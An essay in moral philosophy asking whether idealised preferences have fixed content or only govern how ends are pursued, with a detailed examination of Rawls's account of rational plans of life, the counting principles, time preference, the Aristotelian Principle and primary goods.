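# Do idealised preferences have fixed content, or only fix how ends are pursued?

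## What it means to idealise a preference, and what would count as fixed content

In moral philosophy, idealising a preference means replacing what a person wants with what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better. Many philosophers tie a person's good, or her reasons for acting, to these idealised preferences, because her present ones may rest on ignorance or haste. Some think idealising only helps people pursue ends they already have, while others think that enough knowledge and clear thought would bring everyone to some of the same ends, whatever they wanted at the start.

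In a case adapted from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981), a woman wants a gin and tonic and believes that the glass in front of her contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. She wants gin, and she also wants to drink what is in the glass, but only because she thinks it is gin. If she learns the truth, she will no longer want to drink from the glass. She will still want gin, because the correction has no bearing on whether gin is worth wanting. She need not have been careless to make this mistake. Sobel (2007), in *Practical Reasons and Mistakes of Practical Rationality*, remarks that nothing in Williams's telling suggests that the drinker is foolish or gullible, only that he has a false belief.

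Correction can also add desires. If she has forgotten that there is a bottle of gin in the cupboard, she will want to open the cupboard once she is reminded. That new desire depends entirely on her existing desire for gin.

### Final ends and starting desires

A final end is something a person wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Friendship is a final end for most people. Gin is one for a drinker who simply likes it, but not for one who wants it only in order to sleep. A person's starting desires are the ones she has before any correction. If she likes gin, they include the desire for gin, the desire for the glass in front of her, and whatever else she happens to want that evening.

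Idealisation is a procedure that turns a person's starting desires into the desires they would have under specified better conditions. The simplest such condition is true belief. In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick saw that this may not be enough. He describes a man who drinks champagne that he knows will disagree with him. The man foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so he gives them less weight than he should. Adding vivid imagination to true belief might change his mind, even though he has no false belief to correct.

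Imagination can also change final ends. Someone who wants revenge for its own sake may picture it fully and no longer want it. So the petrol case is a little misleading if it suggests that idealisation changes only means. But a change in one person's final ends differs from an end that the procedure gives to everybody, and some notation helps to keep them apart.

### Idealisation as a function

D stands for a person's starting desires, both final ends and means. I stands for the idealisation, treated as a function that takes D and returns the ideal desires, I(D). For the gin drinker, D contains the desires for gin and for this glass, and I(D) contains only the desire for gin.

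An end is fixed content if it is among the final ends in I(D) for every D the theory admits. A ban on an end is fixed if that end is a final end in some admitted D but in no I(D). Without the requirement that the end appear in some admitted D, ends that nobody ever had would count as banned. The interesting proposals fall between a procedure that changes nothing, so that I(D) = D, and one that gives everyone the same list C, so that I(D) = C for every D.

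If a theory admits only the desires of human adults, an end that all human adults already have may appear in I(D) for every D the theory admits, even though the procedure did nothing to put it there. If the theory also admits the desires of a creature that lacks the end, the end may no longer be universal. Such ends are shared content, which many idealised agents have because their starting desires or circumstances are alike. Fixed content has to appear whatever the starting desires are. A fair test of any supposed example is therefore to widen the range of D and check whether the end still appears in every I(D).

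Two imagined agents, Ann and Ben, illustrate the difference. Ben's only final end is friendship, while Ann's is to count blades of grass, a life John Rawls used as a test case in *A Theory of Justice* (1999). Both want money, and each has a desire that rests on a mistake.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Final end before correction | Counting blades of grass | Friendship |
| Means before correction | Money, to live beside a park; a ticket to see a famous lawn, which is in fact plastic | Money, to travel to his friends; an evening with a man he takes for a friend, who is in fact trying to sell him something |
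| Final end after correction | Counting blades of grass | Friendship |
| Means after correction | Money | Money |

I(D) includes money for both agents, but only as a means. Ann would stop wanting money if she lost her interest in grass and had no other use for it. After correction, the two share no final end. Fixed content would have to be on everyone's list, so two agents are enough to show that there is no final end that this procedure gives to everyone. Ann's case also shows that the procedure does not rule out counting grass.

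Fixed content is much harder to establish than to refute. If ten thousand agents all wanted friendship after idealisation, that would only be evidence of shared content, because the next agent might not want it. A claim of fixed content needs an argument that covers every possible D.

Some bans, however, are easy to establish. Rawls mentions a mathematician who is trying to prove that π is an algebraic number and would give up the aim once he learned that it isn't. Any procedure that supplies the mathematical facts would presumably remove that aim from everybody, so this technically meets the definition of a fixed ban. But it depends only on the aim being impossible, and the bans philosophers argue about concern ends that a person could achieve.

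The example of Ann and Ben assumes its own result, because the correction removes only false beliefs. A philosopher who thinks a life spent counting grass is wasted will say that Ann's correction stopped too early. Understanding this disagreement requires some vocabulary for reasons and rationality.

### Reasons and rationality

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or desire. The fact that there is gin in the cupboard is a reason for the gin drinker to look there, whether or not she remembers it. Her false belief that the glass of petrol contains gin would explain her drinking it, and people would cite that belief as the reason why she drank, but it does not count in favour of drinking petrol.

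In *Rationality and reasons*, Derek Parfit (2001) uses the example of calling an ambulance when this might save someone's life. Few people would deny that this is a reason to call, but philosophers disagree about why. Subjectivism is the view that a person's reasons, or her good, depend on her own desires, actual or idealised. A subjectivist would say that a passer-by has reason to call because she wants the stranger to live, would want it after idealisation, or wants something else that the call would bring about. Objectivism is the view that some reasons depend on what an end is like, whether or not anyone would desire it. For an objectivist, the stranger's life is worth saving, and that can be reason enough to call. Parfit calls these desire-based and value-based theories, and reports that desire-based theories are more widely accepted.

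Subjectivism seems more plausible with smaller examples. Sobel likes a certain ice cream cone dipped in chocolate, which might give him a reason to stop for one on the way home. If he did not like it, he would have no such reason. Few people would look for a further fact about the cone's worth. Sobel divides subjectivism into two claims. The first is that there are no facts about value that desires ought to match, as beliefs ought to match the truth. The second is that desires, once suitably improved, can still have authority over what a person should do.

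Standards of rationality divide in a similar way. Procedural rationality governs how a person forms and pursues her desires, and it rules out no final end because of its content. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea violates a procedural standard, whatever the merits of the drinks. Substantive rationality rules out or requires some final ends because of their content. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, David Hume denied that it is contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. A defender of substantive rationality says that this preference is irrational even if the person who has it knows the facts and his other preferences are coherent.

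The most minimal procedural view is instrumentalism, which Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines as the doctrine that a choice of means can be more or less rational but ends cannot. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, takes subjectivists to limit practical rationality in the same way, at least in the most straightforward versions of their view. A procedural standard can require more, such as good use of the imagination, but it cannot judge the procedure by the ends it produces. Sobel illustrates this with the grass-counter: a subjectivist may criticise the thinking that led someone to a life of counting grass, but not for leading there.

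Some standards are hard to classify as either fixing the content of preferences or fixing only how ends are pursued. Sidgwick held that rational conduct requires equal regard for every moment of one's conscious life. This standard rules out no activity, but it does rule out caring more about today's pleasure merely because it is today's, and a person might have that preference on reflection and for no further purpose.

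### Where common ends could come from

If idealised people turn out to want many of the same things, there are at least five possible explanations, and only some of them would make any content fixed.

Rawls thinks it is rational to want primary goods, such as liberty, opportunity, income and self-respect, whatever else one wants, because they are useful for almost any purpose. As with Ann's and Ben's money, the fact that people want the same useful things is not evidence that they share a final end.

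Human beings also have similar bodies and needs, and grow up depending on one another. Rawls says explicitly that we can't work out what sorts of ends people will have from his definition of a person's good alone. We also need general facts about human desires and abilities. Ends that come from human psychology are shared content, but an agent built differently could lack them without making a mistake.

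Fixed content can also come from whoever designs the procedure. The designer might take "better conditions" to include calm, patience, or sympathy with everyone affected. If they include sympathy, every I(D) will contain some concern for others, and that concern counts as fixed under the definition above. Sidgwick, for example, says that ultimate good, with no reference to a particular person, means what he would seek as a rational being "assuming myself to have an equal concern for all existence". The result contains this concern because he has already assumed it. Sidgwick could reply that reason requires the concern, so it is not merely his choice. That may be right, but it needs its own defence, which the formula cannot provide.

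A fourth possibility is that some ends come with being an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard as holding that the principles of practical reason bind people because anyone who wills anything thereby accepts them. Principles are not ends, but if some end also came with agency, perhaps the end of preserving one's own power to choose, it would be in every D from the beginning. Widening the range of D would not remove it, because anything without it would not be an agent, so it would be fixed content in the full sense.

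Ends that everyone comes to want because they are worth wanting would also count as fixed content. On this account, idealisation works rather like good light, in which people with normal eyesight come to agree about colours. This account holds only if objectivism is true and the ideal conditions make people respond to worth. It is far from obvious that giving Ann ordinary facts would make her do so.

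A single end can have several of these sources. Friendship is useful, most human beings want it, and it is plausibly worth having. So if idealised people all wanted friends, that would not by itself favour any one explanation.

### Two questions

Whether idealisation has any fixed content is a separate question from whether it must have some for the desires it returns to give anybody reasons. A subjectivist like the one Sobel describes can say no to both, holding that final ends may vary without limit and that Ann still has reason to count grass. Another philosopher could agree that ends may vary this way and conclude that idealised desires give no reasons. The *Practical Reason* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this doubt by considering means and ends. If an end is not something it would be valuable to achieve, it is unclear how the fact that a step is necessary for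 it could be a reason to take that step.

An end can also be worth wanting without being fixed. If many different lives are worth living, every final end in every I(D) might be worth having even though no single end appears in all of them. An objectivist who thought this would expect idealisation to produce bans, perhaps on cruelty, more readily than ends that everyone must have.

The modern debate owes much to Hume, Sidgwick and Rawls. Hume thought a passion could be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person chooses means that will not achieve her end. Even then, he added, the fault properly belongs to the judgment. His example of a correctable desire is a longing for some fruit, which ends once the person learns that it does not taste as she supposed. Sidgwick used this kind of correction in a possible definition of a person's good, as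 what she would now desire if she accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, the consequences of every course open to her. He observed that this definition involves no separate judgment of value and no "dictate of Reason". But he thought it closer to common sense to say that a person's good is what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason. Rawls adopted the first definition, applied it to the choice of a whole plan of life, and called the resulting definition of the good "purely formal".

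## Rawls's procedure for choosing a rational plan of life

Rawls idealises whole plans of life rather than single desires. In *Goodness as Rationality*, a chapter of *A Theory of Justice*, he sets two conditions for a rational plan. The plan must be consistent with certain principles of rational choice, given everything relevant in the person's situation. Among the plans that meet this condition, it must be the one she would choose with deliberative rationality, that is, with full awareness of the facts and careful thought about the consequences. Her particular aims are rational if this plan provides for them. For example, her wish to learn the cello is rational if her rational plan includes cello lessons, and Rawls has no separate test for whether the cello is worth learning.

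Plans of this kind are fairly loose. Rawls expects people to leave their later years vague, and by his principle of postponement they should keep their options open while they are unsure what they will want. He even counts the decision to take things as they come as a plan, which may or may not be rational.

If this procedure gives people new ends, those ends must come either from the principles of rational choice or from how a person chooses among the plans that satisfy those principles.

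### The counting principles

Rawls starts with short-term choices, such as where to go on holiday, because a person making them can take her present desires as fixed. He thinks three principles are beyond dispute in these cases.

The principle of effective means is to achieve a given objective using as few means as possible, or to achieve as much of it as possible with given means. The principle of inclusiveness, a name Rawls borrows from the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, is to prefer one plan to another if it would achieve all the other plan's aims and at least one more. The principle of greater likelihood is to prefer, between two plans with roughly the same aims, the one that gives some aims a better chance of being achieved and none a worse chance.

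Rawls gives the example of a traveller who can visit Rome or Paris but not both. The three situations are his, but the percentages below are only illustrations.

| Situation | Chances in Rome | Chances in Paris | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris serves one more aim | Paintings 90%, good food 90% | Paintings 90%, good food 90%, opera 90% | Paris, by inclusiveness |
| Both serve the same aims at different odds | Paintings 90%, good food 90%, opera 40% | Paintings 90%, good food 90%, opera 70% | Paris, by greater likelihood |
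| Each serves an aim that the other does not | Paintings 90%, famous church 90% | Paintings 90%, famous museum 90% | No answer |

When the result is Paris, she does not need to know how much she wants each thing. Even if opera is her weakest wish, she should still go to Paris, because she gives up nothing.

Rawls calls these counting principles because applying them is more or less a matter of counting aims. But the better plan has to include every aim of the other plan and add to them, as Paris does when it offers opera as well as the paintings and the food. If she could achieve three aims in Paris and two different ones in Rome, she might still care more about one of the Roman aims than about everything in Paris.

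This reasoning applies whether or not the aims are good. If the traveller wanted to count grass, and Paris had every kind of lawn that Rome has and one more, she should go to Paris for the same reason.

### Choosing among the remaining plans

When each city offers something that the other lacks, neither plan beats the other. Rawls calls the set of remaining plans the maximal class. He says that each plan in the class is superior to every plan outside it and that no plan in the class is superior to another, but the first claim is slightly too strong. Suppose the traveller could also make a shorter trip to Paris, at the same price, with time only for the famous museum. The longer Paris trip is better, so the short trip is not in the maximal class. But no counting principle makes Rome better than the short trip, because Rome does not have the museum. Rawls could simply define the maximal class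 as the plans that no other plan beats, and nothing else in his account seems to depend on the stronger definition.

Before weighing the church against the museum, she can examine why she wants to see them. If she wants to see both for certain styles of art, and Paris has good examples of all of them, then Paris is the more inclusive plan after all. If she simply wants to see the most famous church in Christendom and the most famous museum, examining her reasons will not help. Rawls expects that people eventually reach aims like these, which no principle lets them compare, and must then decide which they want more.

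Where she should go can depend on how much she wants to see each place. Suppose that repairs have lowered her chance of getting into the church to 60 per cent, while her chance of seeing the museum is still 90 per cent. If she gives the church a weight of 5 and the museum a weight of 3, Rome scores 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 and Paris 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If she lowers the church's weight to 4, Rome scores only 2.4 and she should go to Paris. Rawls objects that the general rule of maximising expected satisfaction gives her no procedure for making up her mind, because she has to decide how much she wants each thing before she can apply it.

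Mandle and Reidy (2014), in *Deliberative rationality*, attribute this kind of choice to a reflective capacity that goes beyond the principles it uses. Rawls's account gives little reason to think that this capacity includes a sense of what is worth choosing, which could easily introduce common ends. He takes the idea from Sidgwick's definition of a person's good, which requires accurate foresight and full imagination. On this definition, Rawls writes, her good is "the hypothetical composition of impulsive forces" that results from such reflection. The forces are her own inclinations, and reflection changes their strength by showing her where they would lead.

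Rawls's further assumptions are also about how the person chooses. She makes no errors of reasoning, has complete and accurate information, and does not misunderstand what she wants. Her preferences are transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Once she has settled on a plan, she can resist temptations to abandon it. Nobody has complete information, so Rawls distinguishes the plan she would choose if she had it, which determines her real good, from the best plan she can make with what she knows. For example, a traveller who goes to Paris to visit an opera house has not acted irrationally if it burns down the night before she arrives.

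Rawls does not require people to value reflection. He thinks they should stop deliberating when the burden of more thought would outweigh its likely benefit, and that someone who dislikes deliberating is not irrational if he is prepared to accept the consequences.

### Criticising an end

Rawls lets people criticise ends as well as means. For example, they can criticise a mathematician's aim of proving that π is algebraic, because no plan to achieve it can succeed. Rawls adds that the attempt might still lead the mathematician to discoveries that made it worth his while, so even this criticism is not an objection to an interest in π.

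Rawls is lenient about desires that rest on false beliefs. Such a desire is irrational only to the degree that the mistake stops the person from carrying out her plan or adopting a better one. A runner may train for years because she wrongly thinks she can make the national team. If the training keeps her healthy and gives her friends, and she would have found nothing better to do with the time, Rawls has no ground for calling her desire irrational. He explicitly allows for useful illusions and says that nothing in his theory up to this point gives true belief value of its own.

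Desires can also have suspicious origins. People generalise too quickly from a bad experience, pick up accidental associations in childhood, or overreact to a period of deprivation. Rawls credits the philosopher Richard Brandt for this line of criticism. A man who often went hungry as a boy may find it hard to spend money in old age. When he understands why, he may discover that he cares less about saving than he thought and more about visiting his grandchildren. But if he finds that thrift suits everything else he wants, Rawls would count his desire to save as rational despite its history.

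These criticisms all concern whether a plan can work or what the person herself wants on reflection, so they do not rule out some unattractive ends. A man who wants to humiliate his colleagues, for no further purpose, may have an achievable aim and no false beliefs about it, and may still want it once he understands where the wish came from. Rawls relies on principles of justice, which he derives separately, to restrain him.

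### Preferring one time to another

Rawls also rejects pure time preference, which means caring more about one moment than another merely because of when it comes. He allows people to give a distant aim less weight because they are less likely to achieve it, but not because it is distant. Sidgwick made a similar demand. It is not obvious whether this is a rule about how to pursue ends or about which ends to have.

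Some kinds of time preference do lead people to abandon their plans. Suppose a woman counts anything she can have this year double, and treats all later years alike. She can have either 95 good days next year or 100 the year after, and she plans on the 100. When that year arrives, the 95 days count as 190, so she takes them. She has abandoned her own plan without learning anything new. A philosopher can criticise her for this without having any view on what she should want.

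Another woman takes a tenth off the value of anything for each year she has to wait. She prefers the 95 days because 100 days a year later are worth only 90 to her by comparison. Her preference is the same whether the choice is ten years away or immediate, so she never abandons her plan. Even if she also knows all the facts and has imagined them vividly, Rawls has to count her as irrational.

Rawls argues that a rational person acts so that she need never blame herself, however things turn out. At each time she should be able to affirm the plan she has been following. He compares this to a principle of right, with the times of one life in place of different people. The woman who steadily discounts the future may well complain at seventy about what she did at thirty, but this gives her a reason at thirty only if she already cares about her later complaints or ought to care about them regardless.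 Rawls says that a person who dismisses the claims of his future self, as he might dismiss those of strangers, does not see himself as one enduring individual. That may be true of her, but failing to see herself that way is not a mistake about how to get what she wants.

Rawls's rejection of pure time preference amounts to a fixed ban. Some people may want good things to come sooner for no further reason, but no plan he counts as rational includes that preference. The ban is narrow, because a person can respect it while pursuing any activity, including counting blades of grass. Perhaps everyone who imagined the future vividly enough would lose the preference, but then Rawls would not need a principle against it.

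Rawls also favours lives that get better over lives that get worse. If someone could have three periods worth 3, 5 and 7, in that order or in reverse, he thinks she should usually choose the life that improves. His reasons are that the pleasures of anticipation may be stronger than those of memory, and that later activities can draw together the results of a whole life. He therefore isn't favouring late times merely because they are late. The preference applies only when other things are equal, so a gymnast whose best years end at twenty-two need not be irrational.

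### Acquiring new interests

A person's desires stay more or less the same over a holiday but change over a lifetime, and she can often predict which desires a choice will give her. Someone who becomes a nurse will come to want things she would never have wanted as an engraver. Rawls applies the principle of inclusiveness to these choices too. One long-term plan is better than another if it would encourage and satisfy all the interests of the other and some further interest. He thinks this principle and the principle of effective means together make it rational to prefer wider and more varied interests, so long as the person can carry them through.

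This looks much more like giving people an end. The traveller who went to Paris for the opera already wanted to hear one, whereas a man with no interest in opera would have to acquire the interest before he could satisfy it. Rawls sees the difficulty and imagines someone objecting that he misses nothing by failing to satisfy desires he can arrange never to have.

Rawls offers two considerations in reply. In the first, he assumes that a person's happiness depends partly on the proportion of her aims that she achieves, which a more inclusive plan tends to raise. If she achieves three of her four aims, for example, then taking up and achieving a fifth raises the proportion from 75 to 80 per cent. Rawls notes that there is no gain if she was already sure of achieving everything in the narrower plan, since five out of five is no better than four out of four. But the person who achieves three of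 her four aims would do better still by giving up the one she fails at, which raises the proportion to 100 per cent. So if the proportion is what matters, there is at least as much reason to drop difficult ambitions as to take up new interests.

Rawls also holds that human beings have a higher-order desire for more inclusive plans, because they enjoy using complex abilities. He calls the claim about enjoyment the Aristotelian Principle. If he is right, people who widen their interests are acting on a desire they already have. But the principle is a claim about human psychology, so any ends it explains are only ends that people share, not ends that rationality requires.

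If long-term inclusiveness is a principle of rational choice, and not only a description of what most people want, Rawls's procedure can give a person the end of having more ends even when none of his own desires supports it. Suppose a man loves only chess puzzles, and could come to love gardening as well without taking anything away from his puzzles. He knows this, has imagined it vividly and does not care. In Rawls's procedure, a plan has to satisfy the principles of rational choice before the person's own preference can select it. If long-term inclusiveness is one of those principles, the life without gardening is not in the maximal class, so it cannot be the rational plan for him even though he would choose it with full information.

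If inclusiveness only describes what most people want, someone who prefers puzzles can rationally keep to them. Rawls lists inclusiveness among the principles of rational choice, but his arguments support only the claim that most people want it.

### The man who counts grass

Rawls tests his "purely formal" definition of the good on a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The man is otherwise intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems.

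Rawls says we would first look for another explanation, for instance that the man acquired an aversion to human company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. But if it is his nature to enjoy only counting grass, and there is no feasible way to change him, then a rational plan for him will centre on this activity, and it is good for him.

The example does not test long-term inclusiveness, because nothing could give the man a new interest and so no more inclusive plan is open to him. The chess player is the harder case, because he could come to love gardening but sees no point in doing so.

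The blog post *Rawls and Practical Reason* (2012) compares this part of the book to what Kant might have written if he had explained in detail how hypothetical imperatives work. These requirements apply to a person only because she has some end. For example, a traveller should book a ticket if she wants to go to Paris. The comparison fits the counting principles well, at least for short-term choices, but it does not fit the rejection of pure time preference, which applies to someone who steadily discounts the future whatever she wants. Rawls says elsewhere in the chapter that the definition alone allows one to say "very little" about the content of a rational plan, which is more accurate than "purely formal".

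W. M. Sibley reached a similar view of rationality in a 1953 article, which Xavier (2025) translated into Portuguese as *O racional versus o razoável*. Sibley imagines two people, A and B, with equally strong claims to a commission on a sale. A can keep all of it and does so, with no thought for B. Sibley calls this selfish and unreasonable, but says it is irrational only if A has misjudged his own interests or does not really prefer to act this way. For Sibley, a rational person understands his ends and how they affect other people. When his ends conflict, he chooses the one he prefers on informed reflection, then takes effective means to it and sticks to his decision. Sibley concludes that if we know only that someone is rational, we don't know which ends he will pursue, only that he will pursue them intelligently.

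Rawls took up this remark in the second lecture of *Political Liberalism* (1993), along with Sibley's distinction between the rational and the reasonable, on which the book depends heavily. Young (2005) explains in *The (Un)Reasonableness of Rawlsian Rationality* that the distinction is meant to help people see why they need a public conception of justice that limits the pursuit of their own ambitions. Rawls needs to treat reasonableness as a separate capacity because, as Sibley states explicitly, rationality alone does not give everyone a concern for fairness. A person can understand exactly how his action will hurt someone else and treat this only as a fact that might affect his own interests.

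Sibley's account is also more purely procedural than the one in *A Theory of Justice*. Sibley's conditions require a person to find out what he really prefers, but they don't rule out a real preference for the near future or for a narrow range of interests.

### Subordinating everything to one end

Late in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls is much harsher about people who put a single end above all others. He calls an end dominant if a person would give up any amount of anything else for the slightest advance towards it. His examples include political power, wealth and the service of God. He reports that Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, thought people should prefer health to sickness and a long life to a short one only so far as this serves God.

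Rawls can see why the idea of a dominant end appeals to philosophers. Someone with such an end could decide between the church and the museum by asking which trip did more for it, and all her other choices would also become calculations of means. But he writes that putting all one's aims below one end strikes us as irrational "or more likely as mad", even though it does not strictly violate the principles of rational choice, or at least not the counting principles. He makes a similar complaint about hedonists who treat pleasant feeling as the dominant end.

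At first, it is unclear how this fits with Rawls's view that a life spent counting blades of grass can be good for someone. If it can, a life devoted to power presumably could be too.

The grass-counter enjoys nothing else, so he gives up nothing he wants by devoting himself to counting. A politician who wants office and also loves his daughter is different. If office is his dominant end, he has to break off all contact with her if doing so raises his chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent. Rawls says that a person's aims are of many different kinds, and that someone who puts them all in the service of one end disfigures himself "for the sake of system". On this reading, the politician has adopted a simple rule because it makes decisions easy, but the rule misrepresents what he wants. He would probably not choose such a plan if he pictured life without his daughter. Rawls can therefore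 criticise him by appealing to the politician's own desires, as he does with the mathematician and the man who hoards his savings.

But the politician might picture all of it, hold only true beliefs, and still choose the extra one per cent without regretting it afterwards. By Rawls's definition the plan is then rational for him and determines his good, as counting grass does for the man in the park. After deriving his principles of justice, Rawls also requires rational plans to be consistent with them, which rules out winning office by fraud. But a politician who treats nobody unjustly can still put office above everything else he wants.

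So calling this politician mad cannot mean that he has reasoned badly. It could mean that he is very unlike other human beings, and Rawls also calls such single-mindedness inhuman. That would be consistent with his treatment of the grass-counter as a fanciful case that the definition must still cover. But Rawls also says that such devotion conflicts with our considered judgments of value, and he tests his theory of the good by how well it fits those judgments. If people who had thought carefully about the politician's life still judged it bad for him, this would count against the definition.

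Rawls could avoid that result by adding a principle that requires some balance among a person's ends. His remark that a dominant end does not violate "the counting principles anyway" leaves room for such a principle, but he does not supply one. It would rule out the politician's ranking even though the politician endorses it with full information. The definition would then no longer be purely formal. Without the principle, Rawls can consistently accept the grass-counter and call the politician mad, but he cannot say that the politician is mistaken about his own good.

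## Where Rawls's shared human ends come from

Rawls could not tell the politician that he was mistaken about his own good, but he expects such people to be rare. He expects most rational plans to leave plenty of room for friendship, meaningful work, cooperation with other people, the pursuit of knowledge, and making and enjoying beautiful things. His definition of the good does not imply any of these ends, since a life spent counting blades of grass could fit it equally well. He reaches them by adding general facts about human beings to the definition.

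Some of the facts are about how much people depend on one another. Most people want others to respect them, or at least not to be hostile, so they have reason to prefer plans that help others as well as themselves. A friendship is good for both friends, and a carpenter's work is good for the people who sit on his chairs. But people can help each other through work that bores them, so Rawls needs a further fact to explain why they want their work to be interesting, or want knowledge that nobody will pay for.

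### The Aristotelian Principle

That further fact is the Aristotelian Principle. Rawls holds that people enjoy using their abilities, innate or trained, and that, other things equal, they enjoy it more as the ability develops or the activity becomes more complex. For example, someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess.

Rawls arranges activities in chains, where each activity uses all the skills of the one before it and more. Arithmetic, algebra and calculus might form one chain. Arithmetic could also begin another, which leads through bookkeeping to running a company's finances. If the principle is true, people tend to move up whichever chains they are on, and simpler activities that used to please them start to seem dull. Which chains they choose depends on their talents and on what the people around them appreciate.

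Nobody keeps moving up a chain of activities forever, because learning also becomes harder. Suppose each new grade on the piano adds 10 units of enjoyment for a gifted player, while the work of reaching grades six, seven and eight takes away 6, 9 and 14 units respectively. She should stop at grade seven. A less gifted player who gains only 7 units from each grade should stop at grade six. Moving up one chain also takes time from others, which is why people tie their shoelaces in the ordinary way. Rawls remarks that a prisoner alone in a cell might well make such routines more elaborate.

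Rawls's evidence for the principle is fairly informal. He points to the play of children and some animals, to the way games and religious practices grow more intricate over time, and to the likelihood that natural selection favoured creatures who enjoy demanding activities. Many people spend their evenings on undemanding activities, but Rawls can attribute this to tiredness or the strain of learning. This makes the principle hard to refute, though he does claim that the tendency it describes is relatively strong.

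The principle also applies whatever an ability is used for. Cheating at cards has its own chain of skills, from hiding one ace to controlling the whole deck, and a cheat may greatly enjoy moving up it. So the principle helps to explain why people want some demanding activity, but not why they should prefer science to cheating. For that, Rawls has to rely on the other facts about human needs and dependence, and on justice.

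Rawls's definition of the good doesn't depend on this psychology. In terms of the function I(D), the Aristotelian Principle describes the desires people start with and how practice changes them, and is not part of I. He uses the grass-counter to make this point. If the principle were false of everyone, the definition would still apply. We would just have less reason to expect people's plans to be alike.

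### Wanting primary goods whatever else one wants

Primary goods look more like something everyone must want, because Rawls holds that it is rational to want them whatever else one wants. He needs them for his theory of justice, which derives its principles from an imagined agreement called the original position. The parties to it are behind a "veil of ignorance": they know general facts about society but not their own social position, talents or ends. A party who does not know whether she loves opera or counting grass cannot favour opera lovers, but she still needs some basis for choosing principles.

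Rawls argues that a person behind the veil of ignorance still knows that she has some plan of life. Almost any plan requires the freedom to form it and act on it, opportunities to pursue it, money to pay for it, and enough self-respect to think it worth pursuing. Having more of these goods will generally make her more likely to succeed, so she should want more rather than less.

Rawls uses the list of primary goods as a premise in deriving his principles of justice, so the argument for that list cannot rely on those principles. It must rely only on what he calls the thin theory of the good, which leaves out the principles of justice that his full theory includes.

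The grass-counter wants some of these goods. He needs the liberty to spend his days in parks, and he already solves mathematical problems for money. But once he has free afternoons and enough to eat, another thousand pounds may not help his plan. *Egalitarianism as Prudence* makes a similar objection by comparing a plan of life to climbing a mountain and primary goods to climbing boots. A climber needs boots, but that gives her no reason to want as many as possible.

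A hermit who has taken a vow of poverty is a harder case. She needs liberty of conscience as much as anyone, since without it the state could forbid her way of life, but wealth is useless to her. Rawls foresees that some people may not want more primary goods "for religious or other reasons", and replies that nobody has to accept them. So a party behind the veil can safely ask for more in case she turns out to love opera, because she can refuse the money without loss if she turns out to be a hermit.

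This reply works only if refusing the money is no burden, and a hermit who finds money tempting might prefer never to be offered it. More importantly, the argument depends on the party not knowing her own ends. It may be rational for her to want wealth in that position, but idealised preferences are supposed to be fully informed, and a hermit who knows her ends has no use for the extra income. So income need not appear in every I(D), even as a means.

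### The objection that the list takes sides

Two early critics thought the list of primary goods favoured some ways of life over others. Adina Schwartz, in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973), argued that if the parties prefer more wealth to less, they will help to create a society built on that preference, and that a woman who discovers she is a socialist when the veil is lifted could not accept such a society. Thomas Nagel, in *Rawls on Justice* (1973), argued that primary goods bias the choice of principles towards individualism and against ideas of the good that depend on relations between people.

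Rawls's reply to the hermit does not work for someone whose ideal depends on how other people live. Suppose a man's ideal is to live in a village where everyone farms the land in common. He can refuse extra income, but that will not create the village. If Rawls's principles encourage his neighbours to buy their own farms, he loses something that no share of primary goods can replace.

Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, states the difficulty more generally. The veil is supposed to stop the parties from favouring any particular ends, so the one preference they keep must itself be neutral between ends. The veil cannot make that preference neutral, because hiding people's ends from them does not change which ends money serves best.

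In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls calls his original account of primary goods a serious weakness. He had left it unclear whether the list rests only on human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person, and he now chooses the moral ideal. In this ideal, people have two moral powers, to form and pursue a conception of the good and to act from a sense of justice, and a higher-order interest in developing both. Primary goods are what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a whole life.

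This is a good answer to the hermit, who may need legal rights and some income as a citizen even if she doesn't want them as a hermit. It only partly answers Schwartz and Nagel, because Rawls's ideal of a citizen is itself a view about how people should live together. He no longer claims that primary goods suit every possible end equally well. Under the new account, the list of primary goods is also not evidence of what rational people would want, because it is based on what they need as citizens rather than what they desire.

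### The rational and the reasonable

The two moral powers correspond to the distinction between the rational and the reasonable, which Rawls took from Sibley. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* compares the rational to Kant's hypothetical imperative and the reasonable to his categorical imperative, which requires a person to do what is right whatever her ends are.

Rawls's example of dividing a cake helps to show how rationality and the veil of ignorance work together. One man cuts the cake and must take the last piece. He wants as much cake as he can get, so he cuts it evenly. He only has to be rational, because the rule that he picks last makes the result fair. In the original position, the parties likewise try to get as many primary goods as they can, and take no interest in how the others do. The veil makes their choice fair, because none of them can tell which principles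 would favour her.

The cake differs from the original position in that people know in advance that equal slices are fair, and they choose the rule because it produces them. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice. He wants the original position to be pure procedural justice, which has no independent standard for the right result, so any result of a fair procedure is fair.

In *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper argues that Rawls later gave up this aim. In his Dewey Lectures, published in 1980, he gave the parties a highest-order interest in developing and exercising a sense of justice. Piper says this makes each party want above all to be just. It also makes her care whether the others get a fair share, although Rawls had stipulated that the parties take no interest in one another. And to want to exercise a sense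 of justice, she must already have some idea of what justice is. Piper concludes that the parties now hold the two principles as ends from the start, so their choice of them is unsurprising.

Piper goes too far when she writes that this motive "tautologically requires" the parties to choose Rawls's principles, because a utilitarian could also want to act on principles of justice, whatever they turn out to be. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls gives the parties a capacity for justice only in the formal sense that they can rely on one another to follow whatever principles they agree on. He also says openly that he designs the original position to get the solution he wants, and defends the design by how well its results fit people's considered judgments.

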